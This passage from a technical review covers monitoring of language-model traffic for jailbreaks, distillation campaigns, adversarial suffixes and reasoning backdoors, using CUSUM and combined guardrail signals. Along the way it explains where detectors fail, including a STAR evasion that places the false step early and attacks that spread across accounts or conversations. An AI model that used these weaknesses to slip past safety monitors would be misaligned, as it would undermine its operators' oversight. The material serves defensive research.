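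Ordinary users can look coordinated too, an obstacle Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. Students with the same homework deadline send the same problem, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than any of these groups. If it isn't, the detector's false alarm rate limits how often it can catch the campaign. For example, if a group of ordinary users sends prompts with the same distribution as the campaign's in 5% of weeks, a detector with false alarms in 1% of weeks can catch the campaign in at most 1/5 = 20% of weeks. In one trial, ordinary accounts working through a standard maths test set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did.

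### A changing supply of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety rules. Successful ones spread from user to user, so a surge can look coordinated even if nobody organised it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for studying how jailbreaks change. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts, dated February to December 2023. The ordinary prompts come from WildChat.

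Most of the jailbreak arrivals are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and drew ten a day according to their votes and how fast those votes were rising. They collected another 900 jailbreaks from dated forum posts and prompt-sharing sites, and relabelled these by hand. They inserted a different harmful request into each template that lacked one.

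A classifier trained on the first month of labelled data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The team then retrained it weekly on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the retrained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the original. Retraining with correct labels did no better. But when the first classifier had only one week of labelled data, retraining on its own verdicts did slightly worse than not retraining (97.5% of jailbreaks caught against 98.0%, with 1% of ordinary prompts flagged).

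Self-training works only while new attacks resemble old ones closely enough for the classifier to label them correctly. That resemblance is likely in the simulation because it reuses 76 templates and changes their popularity gradually.

Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring to detect unfamiliar attacks. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system separates the jailbreak template from the request, inserts ten other harmful requests into the template and sends them to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, again while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. On two types of automated attack missing from the dataset, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts, while the retrained classifier caught 10% and 14%.

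Both methods judge prompts individually, and the experiments did not include CUSUM or measure how many prompts arrive before a campaign is detected. A drift detector could still help decide when to retrain the classifier. For example, the scores of new jailbreaks might begin to fall weeks before the classifier misses many of them. If a new template spreads widely, the detector could also monitor the stream of near-identical copies.

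### Campaigns that laboratories have reported

Since February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on several distillation campaigns. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in campaigns by three rival laboratories. The campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic's broader threat report in September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes its largest distillation case to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The report also describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed its customers' requests to Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot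 AI spearheaded a campaign*.

OpenAI described an attempt in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The table compares these campaigns by the average number of requests per account.

| Campaign, as the provider describes it | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, against Anthropic | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, against Anthropic | Nearly 3 million on the peak day | Over 3,500 | About 850 that day |
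| Moonshot, relayed through Anthropic | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Hidden reasoning, against OpenAI | 16,000 in two days | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

An account-level CUSUM that needs 360 prompts could have worked in the first two cases, but in the last two the average account would have sent too few prompts.

The OpenAI case also shows how diluted an attack can be. The company has not said which service received the 16,000 requests, but if it was ChatGPT, and it still received 2.5 billion messages a day, as it had a year earlier, they made up about three in every million messages. Even with δ = 3 and false alarms limited to one every ten days, a CUSUM on the mean score would take about 200 days to detect them, and one that counts scores above 3 would take about ten. Detection would be much faster if someone already knew a precise pattern to look for. If only one ordinary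 message in 100 million matched it, a CUSUM on the number of matches would need about five hostile requests, or roughly a minute of traffic.

OpenAI's detection delay could be anything from a few days to almost four weeks, because the reported dates don't establish when it first noticed the activity. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives 1 July as the start, 24 and 25 July as the spike, and 28 July as the day by which OpenAI had fully disrupted the operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* refers only to the "earliest observed activity", which investigators could have found later in the logs.

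The companies have disclosed some of the signals they use. For one of the three early campaigns, Anthropic lists synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It used internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details to attribute the campaigns to particular laboratories. The Tribune reports that OpenAI started from the extraction pattern and found related prompts from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says the company combines classifiers and technical protections with investigations of coordinated attempts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). There seems to be no public statement that either company uses CUSUM.

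Metadata matters most when the text contains little evidence of an attack. Relayed customer requests come from real people, and Khilar argues that they may be impossible to detect from text alone. Prompt monitoring becomes more useful after metadata has exposed part of a campaign. When Khilar's monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of them all, but it used thresholds and a campaign size that an operator wouldn't know in advance.

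No single provider sees all of a campaign's traffic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) warns that campaigns spread their traffic over several providers and platforms. Some attributions remain contested. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence linking part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, and Moonshot has denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

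### Telling a campaign from a news event

After an alarm, an analyst can look at who has sent prompts since the estimated change point. A news story typically brings one or two questions each from many established accounts. A campaign is more likely to rely on new accounts, or on a few accounts that send far more than usual. But the average of four requests per user in the OpenAI case would not look unusual for a major news story, so the analyst should check the accounts' age and payment details as well as how many requests they send.

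Timing can help separate a coordinated campaign from a surge of interest in a news story. Interest in news usually jumps when the story breaks, fades over hours or days, and follows the waking hours of the countries concerned. Traffic that stays level through the night, or stops and starts on many accounts at the same moment, suggests automation. Shared timing can also link accounts outside chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* connects two groups of accounts on the social network X partly because they had quoted the same post within a few hours of each other. But a company's scheduled software can also produce regular traffic, so timing alone does not show hostile intent.

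Near-identical prompts are hard to interpret because ordinary users also copy popular prompts and homework questions. For this reason, Khilar's monitor gives a higher score to groups that concentrate on one topic without many near-duplicates. Analysts should therefore look at what varies between the prompts. Hundreds of students may send the same maths problem, whereas someone collecting training data is more likely to send hundreds of different problems in the same format. A customer testing the model on a standard set of problems would also do this, and sometimes the only way to learn the purpose is to ask the customer.

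Refusal rates mainly help detect campaigns that make openly harmful requests. A wave of failed jailbreaks raises the rate, but successful jailbreaks don't, because the model answers them. Distillation prompts about coding or data analysis seldom give a model reason to refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in cyber operations. OpenAI's models consistently refused openly malicious requests, but most of the activity consisted of requests that looked harmless. The refusal rate can also rise without a campaign when a poisoning or bombing is in the news and worried or curious people ask how it was done.

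## Does accumulating evidence help within one prompt or conversation?

Page's recursion can also run within a single conversation, with one score per turn, or within a single prompt, with one score per token. These streams are short, and the operator must judge each one separately, in time to block a reply.

### Error rates for short streams

Average run length is not very useful for a conversation that ends after five scores. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, CUSUM takes about ten scores to detect a one-sigma shift, twice as many as the conversation contains. The operator instead needs to know the share of harmless conversations that trigger an alarm at any turn (the false-alarm rate per conversation) and the share of hostile conversations that the detector catches (its recall).

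Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to set the threshold. The operator runs the detector on n harmless conversations and counts how many, F, trigger an alarm at a trial threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below ε on average, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 harmless conversations and a target of 5%, up to four may trigger an alarm. The rule treats each conversation as one observation, so its turns can depend on one another in any way, and the correlation between prompts that interferes with a traffic monitor is not a problem here. The calibration conversations must still resemble later ones.

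Very low false-alarm rates need very large calibration sets. If a million prompts a day arrive in conversations of five, a 1% false-alarm rate per conversation means 2,000 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one every ten days requires a rate of one in two million, and certifying that rate with this rule takes at least about two million harmless conversations.

### Spread-out and concentrated evidence

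Adding up scores across a conversation improves detection when the evidence is spread over many turns, but makes it worse when the evidence is concentrated in one turn. Suppose a conversation has five turns with independent, normally distributed scores, and the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of harmless conversations. The table shows the share of hostile conversations that two simple rules catch.

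| Hostile conversation | Sum of the five scores | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn scores one sigma high | 72% | 39% |
| One turn scores three sigma high | 38% | 76% |

CUSUM falls between the two rules, and a larger tolerance makes it behave more like the highest single score.

The second row may explain a result in *HRGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for relationship manipulation in conversations with AI agents. Adding a cumulative score to the per-turn score made almost no difference, because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the threshold.

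Averaging the scores of a conversation's turns is a poor substitute for adding them, because twenty turns that each score 0.5 have the same average as one such turn (Corll 2026, *Peak + Accumulation*). Corll's formula starts from the highest score and adds to it when more turns look suspicious. With scores from simple text patterns, it caught 91% of artificially assembled attacks and flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 harmless conversations. Nearly all of the harmless conversations were real ones from WildChat. The formula caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, where each turn is innocently worded, because the scores contained no evidence to add up.

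### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, look for that missing evidence inside the model. Before the model replies to a turn, their detector reads its hidden state, the numbers that one of its layers computes from the conversation so far. It reduces them to 69 numbers, five of which measure directions linked to refusal. A small network converts these into a risk score r between 0 and 1, and CUSUM adds up the log-odds:

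G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + ln( r_t / (1 − r_t) ) − κ)

κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose it is −2.2, a risk of 10%, and three turns have risks of 20%, 30% and 40%. They add 0.8, 1.35 and 1.8, so the total reaches almost 4 although every turn's risk is below 50%. Subtracting κ only centres the scores, so the tolerance in the usual CUSUM notation is zero.

When the total is just below the threshold, in what Yan and colleagues call the grey zone, the detector simulates how the conversation might continue. A small model predicts the next three turns sixteen times, eight with user messages drawn from past attacks and eight with messages from harmless conversations. If the attack versions end with a much higher average total than the harmless ones, the detector raises an alarm at once. The simulation takes less than a tenth of a second.

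The main test used XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 artificial attack conversations that average five turns. The attacks targeted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues measured how many turns before the model first complied the alarm came. They counted a reply as compliance if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it harmful. They compared the detector with five guardrails that judge each turn separately and three methods that retrain the model to refuse. The table includes the guardrail and the retraining method with the highest AUC, along with WildGuard, a widely used guardrail.

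| Method | Type | AUC | False positives | Warning before compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | CUSUM with simulations | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| TARS | Retrained model | 0.895 | 5.9% | 0.38 turns |
| SelfDefend | Separate turns | 0.818 | 22.0% | −0.07 turns |
| WildGuard | Separate turns | 0.650 | 22.4% | −0.53 turns |

On two other collections, SafeDialBench and SafeMTData, the AUC was 0.912 and 0.915, with warnings of 1.20 and 1.06 turns. Corll's text patterns caught nothing on SafeMTData, so the hidden states apparently contain evidence that the wording doesn't show.

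The comparison with the guardrails is uneven. Yan and colleagues trained their detector on attacks from the same collections, while the guardrails ran with their default settings. WildGuard also judged the model's replies, so it could seldom raise an alarm before the model had given a harmful one. The length of the warning also depends heavily on how compliance is defined. If only one of three classifiers has to judge that the model complied, SafeDream's alarm comes on average 1.53 turns after the model complies, though still earlier than the alarms of the other methods tested under that definition.

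To find out what CUSUM contributes, Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time.

| Version | Attacks caught | False positives | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without simulations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |
| Simulating attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 turns |

They conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms, but the version without it also caught more attacks, and sooner, as a lower threshold would. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate is 80.8 points with CUSUM and 80.0 without. CUSUM may therefore have done little more than make the detector stricter. A fair test would compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate. The simulations made a clearer difference, since removing them worsened all three measures.

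The gain is small possibly because each hidden state already reflects the whole conversation. If r_t were a perfectly calibrated probability given everything up to turn t, its log-odds would include the evidence from every earlier turn. Adding up these log-odds would count the first turn again at each later one. The correct amount to add at each turn would be the change in log-odds since the previous turn.

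It is also unclear how often the detector would interrupt real users. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, matching each to an attack in topic and approximate length, and Yan and colleagues regenerated any with a turn that a safety classifier flagged. Matching by topic makes the test harder, but a different system wrote the attacks, so the detector could have learned differences in style. Style probably doesn't explain the whole result, because shuffling the turns reduced the AUC to 0.633. If the 7.9% false-positive rate held on real traffic, a service with 200,000 conversations a day would wrongly interrupt nearly 16,000 of them. The detector also needs access to hidden states and new refusal directions for each new family of models.

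### Putting the history into the score

An operator can also give the classifier the earlier turns and use only its latest score. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested this with a detector that flags a conversation if any turn looks hostile. When the detector saw only the current user message, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of hostile ones. When it saw all the user's messages so far, the rates fell to 22% and 4.2%. Flagging 22% of harmless conversations is still far too many for general use. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 82 harmless conversations, which would make them imprecise.

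Accumulating scores adds less when each score already takes the history into account. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single calibrated threshold with e-valuators, which accumulate evidence in a sequential test related to the betting detectors, on model outputs rather than user prompts. In one experiment, people tried to make a model misbehave, and the classifier Llama Guard rated the whole conversation so far at each turn. An accumulating test caught the largest number of harmful conversations there, but the single threshold caught the most on a second dataset, where another classifier rated single replies token by token.

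The single threshold also raised alarms earlier on both datasets and on maths solutions. The measure of delay somewhat favours the single threshold, because the average covers only the failures each method caught. On the maths problems, the accumulating tests caught more failures, and some of the extra ones may have been failures that appear late.

*HoloAegis* is the only detector in this section that tracks a conversation through text embeddings from a separate encoder. In a test on 496 conversations, the difference between its fast and slow moving averages detected attacks with an AUC of 0.730. A single moving average reached 0.684, the last turn alone 0.656, and a window of three turns 0.636. The confidence intervals overlap widely (0.647 to 0.810 for the difference and 0.605 to 0.775 for the single average), so the advantage may be due to chance. The test did not include CUSUM. An ordinary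 change of subject also separates the two averages, which probably limits how well this kind of score can detect attacks.

### Adding up over the tokens of a prompt

A prompt contains many more tokens than a conversation has turns, so a detector has more observations to accumulate. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) accumulate evidence across tokens to find adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm adds to a harmful request and adjusts until the model complies. Early suffixes were gibberish, and a filter could catch them by their high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Newer algorithms produce fluent suffixes that such filters miss.

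The detector, CPD Online, uses entropy instead of embeddings. At each token, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is

H = −sum of p × ln(p)

The entropy of the model's next-token prediction is 0 when the model is certain what comes next and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The detector computes the median and median absolute deviation (MAD) of the entropies in the system prompt, which is the same for every user, and uses them to standardise the entropies of the user's tokens. CUSUM then adds up the standardised values with k = 0 and raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold h.

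The test set contained 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the harmless prompts from a multilingual question collection and a set of instructions to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. Perplexity over the whole prompt then performed near chance, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.51. The strongest competing detector split each prompt into windows of up to 20 tokens and used the highest average surprisal of any window as the prompt's score. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token.

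The table shows F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every prompt in this set would score 0.67.

| Model | Best window | CUSUM, k = −0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
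| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A further test on LLaMA-2-7B gives the best evidence that accumulation helps within a prompt. With entropy as the signal, CUSUM scored 0.82, while using only the highest single token scored 0.70. With surprisal, the scores were 0.87 and 0.73, and widening the window barely improved the 0.73. Accumulation therefore added 12 to 14 points, while switching from entropy to surprisal added 3 to 6. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still kept entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for entropy.

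CUSUM also located the suffix well. On LLaMA-2-7B, none of its alarms on hostile prompts came before the suffix began. However, 20% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Together with the F1 score, this implies it caught about 84% of attacks and flagged roughly one in five harmless prompts. That false-alarm rate is too high for blocking prompts outright, but it could be acceptable for choosing which prompts a slower classifier should check.

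A tolerance of k = 0 works here because the prompts are short. By Siegmund's approximation, harmless text reaches a threshold of h = 30 after about 970 tokens on average, so a long pasted document could easily trigger an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes using a weighted average over tokens also raised too many alarms on long inputs. It replaces that average with the score of the highest-scoring token or the highest average over a short window.

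With k = −0.5, the total rises by half a standard deviation per token even when the entropies are ordinary, so it partly measures prompt length. The hostile prompts in this test carry an added suffix, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts to them on perplexity but not on length, so some of the improvement may come from length. Length can also mislead a conversation detector. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a small test on WildChat in which the number of turns separated escalating conversations from harmless ones better than an accumulated risk score did (AUC 0.68 versus 0.59).

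CUSUM's advantage over windows also depends on having seen the type of attack before. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack method out of the data used to set the threshold and then tested on that method, CUSUM with k = 0 did no better than the best window (average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, against 0.47 to 0.51). These scores are lower than those in the table partly because each test contained far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and no attack in the test tried to keep entropy steady. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not claim that their detector is optimal, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent.

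### Backdoors in a model's reasoning

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, apply CUSUM to the tokens a model writes while it reasons. They look for backdoors planted in the prompt, such as worked examples that teach the model to multiply its answer by 2.1 whenever a certain phrase appears. The score of each token is

s_t = ln P(token given the prompt and the reasoning so far) − ln P(token given the reasoning so far)

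A planted step scores high because it is likely only given the prompt. The score is a log-likelihood ratio, but it compares probabilities with and without the prompt, whereas Page's rule requires comparing probabilities under attack and in ordinary use. Ordinary prompts also make the reasoning that answers them more likely, which is presumably why the detector needs a tolerance as large as 2.0. Its threshold is 8.5, and it ignores the first ten tokens because their probabilities are unstable.

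The benefit of accumulating evidence varied by task. For one attack on Llama 3 8B, with false positives held at 5%, removing CUSUM cut the share of attacks caught from 100% to 0.6% on commonsense questions and from 99.7% to 71% on one set of maths problems. Removing it made no difference on two other tasks.

Park and colleagues also tested an attack that puts the false step at the start of the reasoning, before the detector starts counting. They argue that evading detection this way ruins the attack, and in many cases it did. But on multi-step yes/no questions, the altered attack still succeeded 60% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B, and the detector caught 0.3% of cases. Against Qwen3 32B, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and the detector caught 25% of cases.

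### What carries over to a prompt stream

Adding up scores helps when each one contains a little new evidence, and a campaign diluted in traffic is an extreme case. The same principle therefore applies to traffic monitoring, but the settings need to be different. With k = 0, a traffic monitor would need a threshold of about 3,160 for an ARL of 10 million prompts, and would then take about 32,000 prompts to detect a 0.1-sigma shift, compared with 1,960 for k = 0.05.

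Conversation detectors and traffic monitors detect different attacks. A conversation detector resets with each conversation, so it can't accumulate evidence against an attacker who sends one request per conversation. It also wouldn't flag the data-analyst prompts in Anthropic's account of distillation, since each is harmless by itself. A traffic monitor can detect both patterns if there are enough prompts, but it has no realistic chance of detecting one successful jailbreak among a million prompts.

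A conversation detector could still supply scores to a traffic monitor. The operator would record the highest total each conversation reached and feed these scores to a second CUSUM. Unrelated conversations give nearly independent scores, so this would avoid the correlation between prompts without discarding four fifths of them. Longer conversations tend to reach higher totals, so the operator would have to standardise the scores by length. Otherwise, a harmless rise in average length would set off the alarm.

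## How is a drift alarm combined with other guardrail evidence?

A drift alarm is evidence about thousands of prompts as a group, while a guardrail usually judges a single prompt or conversation. The table lists four ways to combine the two kinds of evidence and how each tends to fail.

| Method | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding log-odds | Start from the share of prompts that are hostile and add the evidence from each signal | Overlapping signals count twice |
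| Gating | Run a costly check only if a cheap score reaches a threshold | Attacks that the cheap score misses never reach the costly check |
| Learned combiner | Train a model on labelled examples to weigh the signals | It can fail on attacks unlike its training examples |
| Merging e-values | Average the evidence, or multiply it if the signals are independent | Averages gain little from agreement, and products of dependent signals cause false alarms |

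### An alarm as a changed base rate

The base rate is the share of all prompts that are hostile. Suppose it is 0.1%, and a classifier catches 90% of hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million prompts, it flags 900 hostile and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are hostile, is 8%. If a campaign raises the base rate to 1%, the same classifier flags 9,000 hostile and 9,900 harmless prompts, and its precision rises to 48%, so each flag is about six times as likely to be right.

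Computer security has long faced the problem that most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Axelsson (2000) gives the example of a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still lacked a clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

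Bayes' rule gives the adjustment in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-positive rate)

The ratio here is 90, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 11, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 11. If the classifier reports a probability, the operator can convert it to odds and multiply by 10, roughly the factor by which the base odds rose. A 9% probability that a prompt is hostile then becomes about 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) compares this to a disease outbreak, when a diagnostic classifier's results should change with the new base rate.

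The adjustment assumes label shift, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines as a change in how common each class is while the features within each class keep the same distribution. A campaign that uses a new technique breaks this assumption. If the classifier catches only 10% of the new prompts, its precision after the alarm is 15% instead of 48%.

The operator also has to estimate the new base rate. With unchanged error rates, it equals

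(share of prompts flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the share flagged rises from 1.09% to 1.89%. But a harmless change that raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.8% would have the same effect, and the formula would wrongly give a tenfold rise in hostile prompts. An analyst could tell the two apart by reading 100 flagged prompts, since about 48 would be hostile in the first case and about five in the second.

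Without such a check, the operator should account for alarms with harmless causes. If these make up half of all alarms, the average base rate after an alarm is 0.55% and the classifier's precision is 33%.

Knowing where the change occurred helps much more. Suppose the campaign falls into one cluster that normally holds 1% of prompts. About half the prompts in that cluster are then hostile, and if the classifier's error rates are the same there as elsewhere, 99% of its flags in that cluster are correct. In the other clusters, still only about 8% of flags are correct.

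### Adding log-odds and counting evidence twice

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + …

Each ℓ is the log-likelihood ratio of one signal for hostile versus harmless prompts. A flag from the classifier adds ln 90, or 4.5, and the rise in the base rate adds 2.3. The sum is correct only if the signals are independent both among hostile prompts and among harmless ones.

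Two signals computed from the same embedding rarely meet this condition. For example, a prompt in an unusual language may be both far from the centroid and in a rare cluster. In the extreme case, an operator runs two copies of the same classifier and counts both flags. At a base rate of 0.1%, the calculated probability rises from 8% to 89%, even though the second copy adds no information.

Adding the log-likelihood ratios of two scores also overstates the evidence when the scores partly overlap. Suppose both scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, both average δ higher for hostile prompts, and their correlation is ρ within each class. The correct combined log-likelihood ratio is then the sum of the separate ratios divided by 1 + ρ. With δ = 2, ρ = 0.8 and both scores at 3, the sum is 8, but the correct value is 4.4. At a base rate of 0.1%, a value of 8 implies a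 75% probability that the prompt is hostile, while 4.4 implies 8%.

An operator can also count the alarm's evidence twice. Half the prompts in the cluster above are hostile, so a prompt from that cluster has a 50% chance of being hostile. The campaign's prompts are about 100 times as likely as ordinary ones to fall in the cluster, but the 50% already includes that evidence. Counting it again would wrongly raise the probability to 99%.

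*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system averages the log-odds from a linear probe on the protected model's activations and a separate classifier, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Averaging the log-odds instead of adding them limits double counting, because two identical signals give the same result as one.

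Cunningham and colleagues also compared pairs of signals on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's rankings correlated less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' rankings did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, so the results are slightly optimistic. For a prompt monitor, account age or request timing is likely to add more to an embedding score than a second embedding score would.

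### Gating a costly check

The same system uses its probe as a gate, which checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the classifier. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A false positive from the probe usually only adds some computation, so its threshold can be low. For an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the gate to forward the vast majority of known attacks, which is a better starting point than choosing how many classifier calls to save.

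*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces such cascades to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and rejected most negative examples. A gate can also forward the cases with the most uncertain scores instead of those with the highest scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested this with a probe and several language models. In some cases, combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

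Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online, their CUSUM on token entropies, as a gate for two versions of the safety classifier LLaMA Guard. The test stream contained 17,297 prompts, 724 of them with adversarial suffixes. LLaMA Guard judged only the prompts whose highest CUSUM total reached a threshold, and the system treated the rest as harmless.

| System | Guard calls avoided | Recall | Precision |
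|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA Guard 1 with gate | 42.2% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0% | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 with gate | 33.8% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

These savings come from the gate threshold that avoided the most calls among those tied for the best F1 score when rounded to two decimal places. At the threshold with the highest unrounded F1, the gate avoided 22.3% and 16.7% of calls. Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked both thresholds using results on this stream, so the savings on new traffic could be smaller.

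With LLaMA Guard 1, the gate lowered recall, letting roughly 20 more attacks through. F1 did not fall, because the gate also removed roughly 45 false positives. Any gated system flags a prompt only when both detectors respond, so an attacker needs to evade only one. Flagging a prompt when either detector responds would force the attacker to evade both, but it would combine their false positives and save no guard calls.

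The high precision depends on how common hostile prompts were in the test stream, where they made up 4.2% of the total. LLaMA Guard 1 flagged about 1.1% of the harmless prompts. If only 0.1% of prompts were hostile and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 7%.

An operator can also use a traffic alarm to choose which prompts a guard model checks before they are answered. LLaMA Guard 1 took 0.55 seconds per prompt on one data-centre GPU in this test, so checking a million prompts a day would take about 153 GPU-hours. If an alarm points to a cluster of 20,000 prompts a day, checking the whole cluster would take about three GPU-hours. The operator can also check stored prompts from the estimated change point onwards. These later checks cannot block answers already sent, but they can help identify the accounts involved.

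### Learning how to weigh the signals

A learned combiner can discover from labelled examples which signals overlap and when each one is useful. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* compares this approach with fixed weights. The study concerns what it calls conversational risk accumulation, in which a conversation becomes harmful although every turn looks acceptable by itself. It uses three signals:

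- Drift is the cosine distance between the embedding of the user's first request and that of the conversation so far.
- Information accumulation measures how much sensitive detail about people, organisations and places the model has disclosed.
- The compliance gradient measures whether the model's refusals are becoming less frequent.

The fixed formula gives these signals weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. On 240 artificial conversations of eight turns each, it had an AUC of 0.60. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of hostile conversations, it flagged 67% of harmless ones.

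The formula worked well on two types of attack, with AUCs of 0.98 or more, but its AUC was only 0.16 on the third, in which the user gradually collects facts about a person. The study attributes this to the harmless versions, which concern historical figures such as Marie Curie and contain more names that the information signal recognises. Its ablations point to the drift signal instead. Drift alone had an AUC of 0.00 on this attack, meaning every harmless conversation ranked above every hostile one, and removing it raised the formula's AUC to 0.68. Embedding drift can therefore do worse than chance on one kind of attack, and a fixed weight can't correct for that.

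The learned combiner is a small recurrent network whose inputs at each turn are the three signals and five other features, such as response length. The table gives AUCs for the original conversations, versions paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini, and attacks written by people.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Learned combiner | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
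| Combiner trained to ignore attack type | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3, full transcript | not tested | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard, full transcript | not tested | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The paraphrased test for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard included two more types of attack. The fall from 0.99 to 0.83 suggests that the first combiner had partly memorised the benchmark's wording. The second combiner learned an internal state that was uninformative about the type of attack. This made it less accurate than the first on the original wording but equally accurate after paraphrasing.

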